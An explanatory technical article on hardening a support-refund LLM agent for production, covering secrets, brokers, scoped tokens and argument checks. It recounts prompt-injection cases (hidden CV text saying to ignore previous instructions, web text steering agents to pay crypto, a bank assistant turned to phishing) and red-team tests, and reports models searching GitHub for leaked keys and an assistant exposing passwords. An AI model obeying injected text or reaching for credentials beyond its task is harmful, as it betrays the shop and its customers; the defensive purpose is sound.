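# Moving an LLM Agent from Lab Prototype to Production: Secrets, Rate Limits, Approvals, Monitoring and Log Retention

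## What separates a lab prototype from a production agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software. It can answer questions in text like a chatbot, but it can also look up an order, edit a file, send an email or pay out money. Companies use agents for programming, research and customer support, and a developer can now build one that works in a demonstration within hours. Preparing the same agent to work unsupervised on customers' accounts takes much more work. Most of that work is on the ordinary software around the model, which determines where passwords are stored, how many actions the agent may take, who must approve the risky ones, and what records are kept.

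### How an agent works

People have used the word "agent" loosely. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls gathering 211 definitions from Twitter users before he settled on defining an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or issue a refund by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request to read or change something outside the model, and ordinary code carries out the request. That code is part of the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its state.

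*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Builders can add other stopping points. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists an exhausted budget and a refusal alongside a finished task.

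The example from here on is an invented online shop. Its support agent handles 400 tickets (customer requests) in an eight-hour day and makes six tool calls on each, which comes to 2,400 calls a day, or five a minute. It issues about 40 refunds a day, averaging $30 each and totaling about $1,200. A person must approve any refund above $100, and about two a day are that large.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests the customer's record, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the prompt. Three more calls fetch the order, the courier's delivery report and the shop's refund rules. The fifth call issues the refund and the sixth sends the reply. No money moves until the harness acts on the fifth call, so the harness is a natural place to put a check. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes the same division of labour, in which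 the harness controls whether the actions chosen by the model are carried out.

A rule in the prompt is much weaker than a rule in the code. Codex sends the model a written description of what it may do, but a separate sandbox enforces the limits by restricting what commands can touch. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The shop can make large refunds less likely by forbidding them in the prompt, but to stop them it needs code that compares the amount with 100 before paying.

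The harness also affects how well the agent works. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on a programming test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Liu concludes that buyers and regulators should evaluate the model and harness together. Putting the same model in a new harness in effect creates a new, untested agent.

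### Prototype and production

A prototype is an agent that its builders run on test data or under their direct watch. An agent is in production when its actions affect real users, money or data and its builders are not watching each one. This distinction does not depend on how good the model is, so an excellent agent working through made-up tickets is still a prototype. If an agent answers ten real customers overnight, it is in production even if it is mediocre, whatever the company calls the pilot. If the shop's developer connects her prototype to the live payment account, it remains a prototype while she checks every step and is in production once she leaves it running unwatched.

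The distinction drawn here leaves out quality, even though builders spend much of their effort on it. *Production AI Agents* (Freitas, 2026), an account of launching agents at the software company PagerDuty, describes the work of getting from a demo that works about 90% of the time towards 99%, then 99.9% and beyond. The team's initial test questions covered roughly 95% of cases, but real users brought combinations that nobody had tried. If the shop's tests covered the same share, they would miss about 20 of its 400 daily tickets. Errors also build up over a run. If each tool call were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 6% of six-call tickets would contain a mistake, or 23 a day.

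Quality matters a great deal, but it changes only how often things go wrong. A 2026 Anthropic engineering post divides deployment risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one failure could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because people give more capable agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. Deploying a better model can therefore make accidents rarer but larger. *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps* (Malandrino, 2026) similarly describes production as "an operational contract" rather than a quality bar.

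### Prompt injection

In production, the agent reads tickets written by strangers instead of test data written by its builders, and the model receives those tickets in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the agent will process, hoping the model will follow them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can add hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

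David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its real instructions, mark outside content as data, or filter suspicious phrases. Some of this helps, but filtering known phrases helps least because an attacker can always reword them. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

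Current models resist most attacks. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's work, reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. A lab demo resembles the first case, but a public support desk is closer to the second, since anyone can open another ticket, read the reply and adjust the wording.

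*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where attackers had hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Hostile text can also arrive in what look like ordinary records. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, a security vendor's account of its own test, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe using the description field of a two-cent transfer to turn a bank's assistant into a channel for phishing.

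David C advises builders to design as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call. At the shop, that means assuming anyone who can open a ticket can issue refunds. He recommends restricting what the system can do through safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice if the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Five lab shortcuts and what breaks them

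The shop's developer built her lab version quickly by leaving five gaps, each a sensible way to save time. The harness reads her own API key, which the payment service accepts as proof of identity, from a configuration file. Nothing caps the number of calls. When the model requests a refund above $100, the program prints a question in her terminal and waits for her to type "y". It also prints each step to the screen and to a text file that only she reads and that has no deletion date.

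A developer can keep a payment service key in a file on her laptop with little risk while it only gives access to a test account, and she can replace it in a minute. If the live agent still uses her key when she leaves the company a year later, cancelling the key stops the agent, but leaving it active lets a former employee issue refunds. The payment service also records the agent's actions under her name, so its records don't distinguish them from her own. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among agents or protect poorly, and then act under a trusted agent's identity. If the agent can read the configuration file that holds its key, an attacker can also try to extract the key through prompt injection.

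**Missing rate limit.** In the lab, a developer can stop the program when she sees it repeating itself. In production, an agent may run for hours with nobody watching, and agents are prone to repeating actions because they retry after ambiguous failures and can restart their own plans. Suppose the payment service pays a $30 refund but its confirmation gets lost, the model requests the refund again every ten seconds, and the service treats each request as new. The agent would pay out $1,200, a normal day's total, in under seven minutes. Concurrent runs make the problem worse, since each run can look reasonable by itself while no part of the system adds up the total.

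Console approval, where someone types "y" to allow a refund, is a decent check when that person wrote the program and has the test order in front of her. But with two large refunds in an eight-hour day, nobody will sit at a terminal waiting to approve them, and a server may not have a terminal. The run then hangs while the customer waits, or somebody changes the default answer to yes. If several runs share one window, a "y" meant for one refund can approve another. The program also doesn't record who typed it.

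A developer testing a prototype reads every line of the log because watching the agent is her job that week, but in production nobody will read 2,400 calls a day by eye. Many of the worst lines look normal anyway. Malandrino notes that a success code from another system no longer means the action was correct, since a refund to the wrong customer also goes through. Failed calls are worth watching too. David C recommends logging enough to spot a run of odd failures, which may be the earliest sign of an injection because an attacker usually needs several tries to refine one.

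**The prototype's logs have no deletion date.** Unlike the prototype's made-up customers, real customers have privacy to protect and may dispute refunds, and the shop has legal duties to them. At 2,400 calls a day, the shop would accumulate about 876,000 tool-call records in a year, many with names, addresses and complaints. Keeping them all forever exposes customers if the file leaks and may break privacy law. If someone deletes them to clear a full disk, the shop has no records to use in a dispute.

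These failures can also combine. The six agencies describe a scenario close to the shop's, in which an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component, grants it broad access at start-up and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises the component can then reach account-management functions, because the agent relies on old permission decisions, and can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, for now, to use them only on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes paying refunds.

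### Four functions of controls

Some controls prevent a bad action. Others limit the damage, so that a failure costs $200 when it might have cost $20,000. Some detect the action while there is still time to respond, and some let people reconstruct it later, when a customer, an auditor or a court asks what happened.

AWS's *Types of security controls* divides controls a little differently, into preventative, proactive, detective and responsive ones. Proactive controls stop people from creating non-compliant resources, and responsive controls lead to repairs. For agents, limits should be a separate category because prompt injection has no complete fix, so some bad actions will get past prevention. Detection and reconstruction both use logs, but they are worth separating because an alert needs a few facts within minutes, while an investigation may need the whole sequence of events months later.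 The US government's standard catalogue of security controls has separate entries for the two. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces the requirement to review audit records at a set frequency for signs of unusual activity, and McLennan Community College's *Audit Record Retention* describes the requirement to keep logs long enough to support later investigations.

| Gap in the lab version | Main function of the missing control | What can still go wrong once it is in place |
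|---|---|---|
| Developer's key in a file | Prevent theft of the key; limit what its holder can do | The agent misuses actions that it is allowed to take |
| No cap on calls | Limit | Wrong refunds that stay under the cap |
| Approval by console prompt | Prevent | Refunds of $100 or less, which nobody reviews |
| Nobody reads the logs | Detect | Money leaves before anyone responds to the alert |
| No deletion date | Reconstruct | The record explains the loss but does not stop it |

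At the shop, approval covers only two refunds out of 40, though it looks like the strongest of these controls. The other 38 total just under $1,000 a day, and for those the shop depends on its limits and on somebody noticing a problem.

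## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

The developer's payment key is a secret, a value such as an API key or password that grants access to whoever holds it. The payment service checks only the key, so a thief who copied it could issue refunds from another country without contacting the shop's agent.

The shop can hide the key, so that fewer people and programs can copy it, and it can limit what the key permits. Even if the shop hides the key perfectly, an agent whose key permits unlimited refunds can issue them without stealing the key. A thief who finds a key online that only permits looking up past payments can read those records but can't move money.

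### How a pasted key spreads

If the developer pasted the key into the agent's instructions so that the model could include it in refund requests, the harness would send it to the model again with the rest of the prompt after every tool call. A ticket with six tool calls takes seven model calls, including the one that writes the final message, so the shop would send its payment key to the model's supplier about 2,800 times a day.

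Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) list where copies of the key then build up in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The harness saves the conversation history, and the log records the prompt. An agent that keeps notes between tickets may store the key in its memory, and one that writes scripts may put it in the code. If the payment service rejects a badly formed request, its error message may repeat the request, including the key. Most of these systems are designed to keep text and make it searchable, so deleting the original message leaves the copies in place.

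A key can also get into the conversation without anyone pasting it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes how, when an agent opens a file containing a password, the harness adds the file's text to the prompt and sends the password to the model's supplier with every later turn. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, downloadable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. They ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials and found 520 that exposed secrets, 437 of them through carelessness. Of the 1,371 problems in the careless group, 1,007 came from exposed output, mostly debugging lines that print a credential to the screen. In an ordinary program only the developer sees such a line, but agent frameworks capture printed output and give it to the model, so anyone who can talk to the agent can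 ask for the credential.

Saved permissions can also expose credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a new command and offers to always allow that command. Lakera, a security company, found that choosing this option saves the exact command, including any key it contains, to a settings file in the project folder. Developers then publish the file with the rest of the project. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro, another security company, traced 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public repositories (shared project folders) to this feature and related files. Some were in older versions of the files and in stored chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

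### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, publishes a yearly count of secrets exposed on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) during 2025. GitGuardian puts the rise over 2024 at 34%, but its previous edition reported 23.8 million for 2024, which would make the rise about 21%. Public commits grew by 43%, faster than either figure, so the average commit contained no more secrets than before.

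GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. It confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may work too, since GitGuardian can't test every kind of key. The count doesn't show how many of the secrets anyone stole or used. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that show users how to type a key straight into the configuration file. A developer connecting the shop's agent to its order database could leak the password by following such a guide and publishing the project.

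In its full report, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers take less care when they think no outsider will look. It also found that 28% of internal incidents happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste keys while fixing something urgent. Over all of 2025, commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average, but by December their rate had fallen to the rate for human-written commits.

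Expert organisations also expose credentials. In May 2026 Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public repository containing credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts. Thieves can find such keys, and so can AI models. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its models searched GitHub for leaked keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

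### Four places to keep a key

Telling a model to guard a password isn't enough to keep it from typing the password into the wrong site, but never giving it the password is. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models made-up account details and asked them to log in at various web addresses, half of them fake. The models gave details away in 19.9% to 76.7% of the runs with fake sites. Giving GPT-5-mini the real address and telling it to compare that with the site's address cut its leaks from 71.9% to 22.4%. When Claude Opus 4.8 only had to sort an inbox, it leaked in 1.8% of cases, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Newer models may do better.

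The shop could keep its payment key in any of four places. For each place, the table lists who can read the key besides the payment service, which always receives it.

| Where the key is | Who else can read it |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model, its supplier, and anyone with access to the conversation history, logs or memory |
| In an environment variable | The server's administrators and any code running in the same environment, including commands that the model writes; the model too, if the output shows the key |
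| In a vault, from which the agent's code fetches it | The vault's administrators and the code that fetches it; the model too, if that code prints the key or the model can run commands in the same place |
| In a credential broker | The broker and its administrators |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. Storing a key in one keeps it out of the source code and the opening prompt, which may be adequate for an agent that can only look up orders and send replies. It is a poor choice for an agent that can run commands, because one command can list every variable. Anthropic originally ran Claude's generated code in the same container as its credentials, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own ..." (Anthropic, *Scaling Managed Agents*). An agent can also leak credentials by accident. *A missing config file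 triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

A vault is a managed service that stores secrets, controls who may use them and records each use. In *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, Lynch and Panchal describe a system where the model chooses a tool and a separate server runs it. The server proves to the vault which agent and which user it is acting for, and the vault creates a short-lived database password for the job. This is a large improvement on a permanent key in a file. But the password still passes through the tool's code, so a leftover debugging line could print it into the conversation. If the code that fetches the password runs where the model can run its own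 commands, an injected instruction could also make the agent fetch the password again.

A credential broker is a trusted component that adds the secret to an outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. Anthropic moved to this design for its hosted agents. Claude calls tools through a proxy, which gets the credential from a vault and contacts the outside service, so the harness never receives the credential either. OpenAI offers a version for code that expects a key in an environment variable. The variable contains a placeholder, which a network proxy replaces with the real secret only in requests to approved hosts. Such designs are not yet the norm, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes secret handling in agent software as still ad hoc.

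### One refund through a broker

With a broker in place, the refund for the broken kettle would go like this:

1. The model requests a $30 refund and names a connector called "payments". A connector is a stored record of one outside service, with its address, the credential it needs and the part of the request where the credential goes. The model has the connector's name but not the credential.
2. The broker checks the request against rules written in code. In the developer tool fnox, a rule states which secret may go to which web domain, and for which types of request and pages. By default, fnox blocks any host that has no rule. The shop's rule could let this agent send requests to the payment service's refund page and nowhere else.
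3. The broker adds the key. The proxy made by Varlock first verifies that the server at the other end is genuine, then swaps a placeholder for the real key on that one connection.
4. The payment service replies, and the broker removes any copy of the key from the reply before passing it on. Varlock's proxy does this too, and records every request in an audit log. The model receives a confirmation that the refund went through.

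The shop has to set the destination in advance. If the model could choose it, a malicious ticket could make the broker send the key to an attacker's server. The agent program OpenClaw never fills in a secret that has no approved host. For calls to AI models, a router from NVIDIA also removes any credential supplied by the agent's code, then adds the real one. That should make it harder for an attacker to put their own key in a request and receive the shop's data in their own account.

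A broker that only swaps text can't handle certain temporary Amazon cloud credentials, and fnox doesn't support them. With these credentials, the program uses the secret to calculate a signature for each request and never sends the secret itself, so the broker would have to sign the requests.

### Testing a broker

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested a broker of this kind in September 2026. The broker was their company's own product, running in their own account. They ran two experiments from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs, each with access to one connector, and wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

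One experiment used a connector to FRED, a service that supplies economic data. Kenney and colleagues searched the sandbox's environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and two internal addresses from which cloud servers can obtain credentials. They also sent requests to sites that echo back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach the key to a request for the wrong destination. In the other experiment, which used a connector to GitHub, a request that needed a login succeeded although the code making it contained no credential. That success matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

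All 16 security probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. The broker put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so the request was rejected. Nothing leaked, and the team scored this failure separately from the probes. Storing keys centrally doesn't prevent wrong settings like this one. A search for leaks would not have found the fault either, so the shop would need to test each connector with a real request before launch.

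The broker kept keys hidden in the ordinary cases its makers chose to try, but the sample was too small and hand-picked to estimate a failure rate. Even 16 clean results from a random sample would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. The team didn't test redirects, in which an approved site forwards a request to another address, or approved sites that an attacker has taken over, though a determined attacker would probably try these first.

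The team also rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, before and after adding a broker, and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. These scores are the team's judgments, not measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for a secret found in the agent's running environment fell from 20 to 4. But the score for an over-privileged connector, whose key permits more than the job requires, fell only from 20 to 15, a drop of one point in either likelihood or impact.

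It barely fell because a broker changes who holds the key but not what the key can do. Suppose the shop's payment key can also change the bank account that receives its takings. An attacker could use a malicious ticket to get the agent to request that change without ever seeing the key. The broker would attach the key and send the request unless a rule forbade it. The score for prompt injection through outside content likewise fell only from 25 to 12, since the attack influences what the agent chooses to do.

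### Rotation, revocation and clean logs

Revoking a key cancels it, so the service refuses it from then on. Rotating a key replaces it with a new one and retires the old one, on a schedule or after a leak. Deleting a key from a file does neither. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, but the researchers found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies that other people had made.

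Owners often leave leaked keys active for years. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. It suggests that owners are afraid of breaking things by revoking a key, because the same key sits in build systems, software images and settings shared with suppliers. Data from one malware attack supports this explanation, as each working secret appeared in an average of about eight places on the affected machines.

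With a broker, the shop would have one stored copy of the key to replace. For a routine rotation, it could create a second key, store it in the broker and issue a small test refund. It would then revoke the old key and check that the payment service rejects it. After a leak, it should revoke the key at once and accept the interruption. The shop issues a refund about every 12 minutes, so half an hour without a working key would delay two or three customers.

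In OpenClaw, a run copies the stored secrets when it executes its first command, so replacing or deleting a secret later affects only new runs. If the shop replaces a key but forgets to revoke the old one, a long run could keep using the old key. Some access tokens expire by design, and a vault can renew them automatically. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes renewal through an address that the customer sets when creating the credential and can't change afterwards.

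Logs need cleaning too, because anyone who can read a log can use a key recorded in it. Kenney and colleagues advise removing login headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and links that grant access by themselves. They advise keeping the connector's name, the policy decision and an identifier that connects the entries for one request. The shop should remove the secrets before it writes the log, since other systems may copy the entries within seconds. Filters that search for the usual key formats will miss unfamiliar ones, which is another reason to keep keys out of the agent's environment.

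HashiCorp's Vault records a keyed hash of each secret in its audit log, a scrambled value that can't practically be turned back into the original. An investigator who finds a leaked key can compute its hash and search the log for it. Redacting the text sent to the model takes more care, because replacing every file path with "PATH", for example, removes details the model needs for its next tool call. The *SlotGuard* system substitutes consistent stand-ins that keep the form of the original. GitHub (2026) lets coding agents scan code for exposed secrets before they commit a change.

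### Whether a broker concentrates risk

The main objection to brokers is that one component holds every key, so one break-in exposes them all and one outage stops every agent. Many brokers also decrypt the agent's traffic to insert the key. The proxy in Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* works this way, and an attacker who controlled it could read the customer data passing through as well as the keys.

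GitGuardian's researchers found a bug in Smithery.ai, a popular service that hosts MCP servers, that exposed a token with far too much authority. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. Kenney and colleagues cite an actual intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 June 2024 the company disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to users' stored secrets and advised users to replace their keys.

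The objection is strongest against large shared platforms. The shop has only one agent and one payment key, so moving the key from a file to a broker doesn't concentrate secrets in one place. It moves the key from a program that reads strangers' messages to a smaller one that follows fixed rules. This makes a break-in less likely, though the potential damage grows with every key the shop adds. A company with many agents can limit that damage by giving each group of agents its own broker and using keys with limited permissions.

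Lynch and Panchal acknowledge that creating passwords on demand also makes an agent dependent on the vault being available. For refunds this is tolerable, because the shop can queue them for staff until the broker recovers. It would be worse if an engineer put the old key back in an environment variable to get refunds moving and then forgot about it. An agent whose work can't wait would need a backup broker.

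On balance, a broker is worth using wherever an agent reads text from strangers and can run commands, provided somebody checks the settings. Pluto Security reviewed Anthropic's hosted agents and found that credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox. But the default network setting let the sandbox contact any address on the internet, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could still have sent out customer records. OpenClaw's broker is off by default and gives no protection until someone turns it on.

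## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

A broker attaches the shop's payment key to every request its rules permit, so the shop still has to decide what to permit. For each refund, it needs to know which agent is making the request, whom the agent is acting for, and what the agent may do. The identity on the request should be the support agent's own, not that of the developer who built it. Delegation ties the request to the person the agent is acting for, such as the customer with the broken kettle. Authority is the set of actions that a credential or policy lets the agent perform, such as refunds of up to $100 on that customer's order.

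The developer's key obscures all of this, because the agent's requests look the same as hers to the payment service and carry no information about the customer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards institute, describes letting agents use a person's credentials as a common pattern. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. When the developer leaves, the shop could then cancel her access without stopping the agent.

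A separate identity doesn't restrict anything by itself. Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the authority its job requires. None of the support agent's six tool calls changes the shop's bank details, so its credentials shouldn't allow such changes.

Even a minimal set of permissions has to include refunds, which leaves the agent open to becoming a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The term dates from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A stranger can't issue refunds from the shop's account but can write to the agent that does. If a malicious ticket tricks the agent into refunding another customer's order, the payment service receives a well-formed request from the right agent with a valid key. The problem is detectable only if something checks whether the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

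### Exchanging a login for a narrow token

OAuth 2.0, a widely used family of standards for giving programs limited access, can supply that connection. It relies on tokens, which are credentials that a server issues for a limited purpose and time. With a token exchange, the kettle refund would work like this:

1. The customer logs in and opens a ticket about order 7731. The login service issues a signed token containing her customer number, 5182, and the harness keeps it out of the prompt.
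2. The harness sends her token to the shop's authorization server, the program that issues credentials, together with proof of the agent's own identity. The server verifies both and looks up what this agent may do for a customer.
3. The server issues a new token containing both identities. It works only at the shop's refund service, for a refund of up to $100 on order 7731, and expires after five minutes.
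4. The model requests the $30 refund and the harness attaches the new token. The refund service verifies the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time, then compares the order and amount with the token's limits. If everything matches, it passes the request to the broker.

The agent's right to issue refunds comes from the shop, because the customer has no such right to pass on. Her login only determines whose orders the agent may touch. A call should go through only if the shop allows the agent to make it, it concerns this customer, and this ticket requires it. The shop allows refunds, but a refund on a stranger's kettle fails the second condition, and a refund on the toaster she bought last year meets the second but fails the third.

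*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, builds similar limits into each grant of authority. A grant can have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and an agent that passes it on can narrow it but not widen it. A single-use grant would suit the refund, because an agent could refund the same kettle many times in five minutes. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when one agent delegates work to another, code can check, without consulting a model, that the second agent's authority is a subset of the first's.

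Like the payment key, most tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends standards such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove it also holds a private cryptographic key, so a thief who copied only the token from a log couldn't use it.

### Shared, per-user and per-task credentials

The token in this example covers one task. Many companies use broader credentials because they are easier to set up.

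| Credential | What the receiving service can tell | What a misled agent could reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, used by several programs | That one of those programs called | Everything any of them may do, for every customer | Revoking it stops them all |
| Per-user delegation | Which agent called, and for which user | Whatever the user has delegated | The user has to grant access, and often grants too much |
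| Per-task credential | The agent, the user and the task | What that task permits | The shop must define each kind of task, and long tasks can outlast the credential |

A service account is reasonable for a nightly stock count, which has no user to act for, as long as no other program shares the account. Per-user delegation is a large improvement when the user has few rights, but a smaller one when a manager starts the agent, because the agent then receives all of the manager's rights. With per-task tokens, the shop would issue about 400 a day, or less than one a minute, which is a trivial load. Most of the effort goes into deciding what access each kind of ticket requires.

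Expiry causes more trouble. If a $150 refund waits three hours for a manager's approval, a five-minute token will expire before the manager answers. The shop should save the task without any token and request a new one after the manager approves. Issuing tokens that last all day would give a thief all day to use one, and giving the harness a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens, would mean having to protect the refresh token instead. The harness should also check how long its token has left before each step that changes something, so that the token doesn't expire between the refund and the reply confirming it.

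This works because the shop's own server can issue another token at any time. When the data belongs to a user at another company, the agent may need that user's consent while the user is asleep. Paul Carlton raised this problem at a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. He wanted a method that avoids refresh tokens. Others pointed him to several existing proposals but didn't settle on one.

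### The state of the standards

There is no finished standard for agent identity yet, but most of the parts exist. The main IETF proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. It describes how to combine OAuth with WIMSE rather than defining a new protocol. WIMSE is a set of draft standards that running programs use to prove their identity to each other.

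At a June IETF meeting, Yaron Sheffer wanted the WIMSE working group to take up the work, but said Kasselman and colleagues' draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't clearly divide authorization between WIMSE and OAuth. In July another participant objected that the draft conflated definitions. The group adopted it anyway, and by 9 September had replaced it with a draft under the group's own name. An adopted draft is a starting point that the group can still change heavily. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, no WIMSE document has yet reached final publication.

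NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project in February to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and hadn't committed NIST to a demonstration. ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence, the US administration's new name for AI.)

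OAuth already covers one agent calling one refund service, so the shop can ignore most of this. Authority is harder to limit in a chain of agents. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described agents that start helper agents and lend them their own credentials, so that every request appears to come from the first agent. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few handovers, but don't adequately limit authority that passes from agent to agent across companies. A business that builds such a chain will probably have to rebuild parts of it as the standards change.

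### Exposing a tool and authorizing its arguments

Suppose the shop lets the model request refunds through a tool called "refund", which takes an order number and an amount. The harness can check the form of a request, for instance that the amount is a number, but a stranger's order number has the same form as the customer's own. To determine whether a particular refund is permissible, code has to check the arguments, the values the model fills in, against the customer on the ticket.

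Popular software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None had a default check that compares the actual values in each tool call with a policy and refuses calls that fail.

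LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. With Stripe's toolkit, a developer can choose which actions to expose and restrict the underlying key, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's hosted server, which may add its own checks.

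He doesn't call this a software vulnerability, and the frameworks' makers have a fair defence, because a general-purpose framework can't determine who owns order 7731. But it could block any tool that moves money until the developer has supplied a policy, which would keep the developer from overlooking the check.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock payment system and fed it a fixed request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. He then put his own checker, ScopeGate, in front of the tool, and it refused the identical request. ScopeGate contains no language model. It applies these rules in order:

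1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on a list of permitted ones.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A tool that changes something must have an idempotency key where the policy requires one. This is an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and apply it only once.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the checker itself.

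An early version of the third rule refused a request only if the amount was greater than the ceiling. This let through a request to pay NaN ("not a number"), a special value in programming languages for which every such comparison is false. The current version approves a request only after confirming that the amount is in range. The shop's $100 limit could fail as the early version did if the developer wrote it as a simple "greater than" test.

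ScopeGate stopped all 48 of the bypass attempts that Mellafe Zuvic wrote by hand. He also had a language model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the model each time why ScopeGate had refused. Of the 40 requests, 29 were unauthorized, nine were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized requests. Zuvic tested his own product against attacks he chose, so the results don't rule out a bypass by someone else. There is less evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate calls. It accepted all ten in the main test, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

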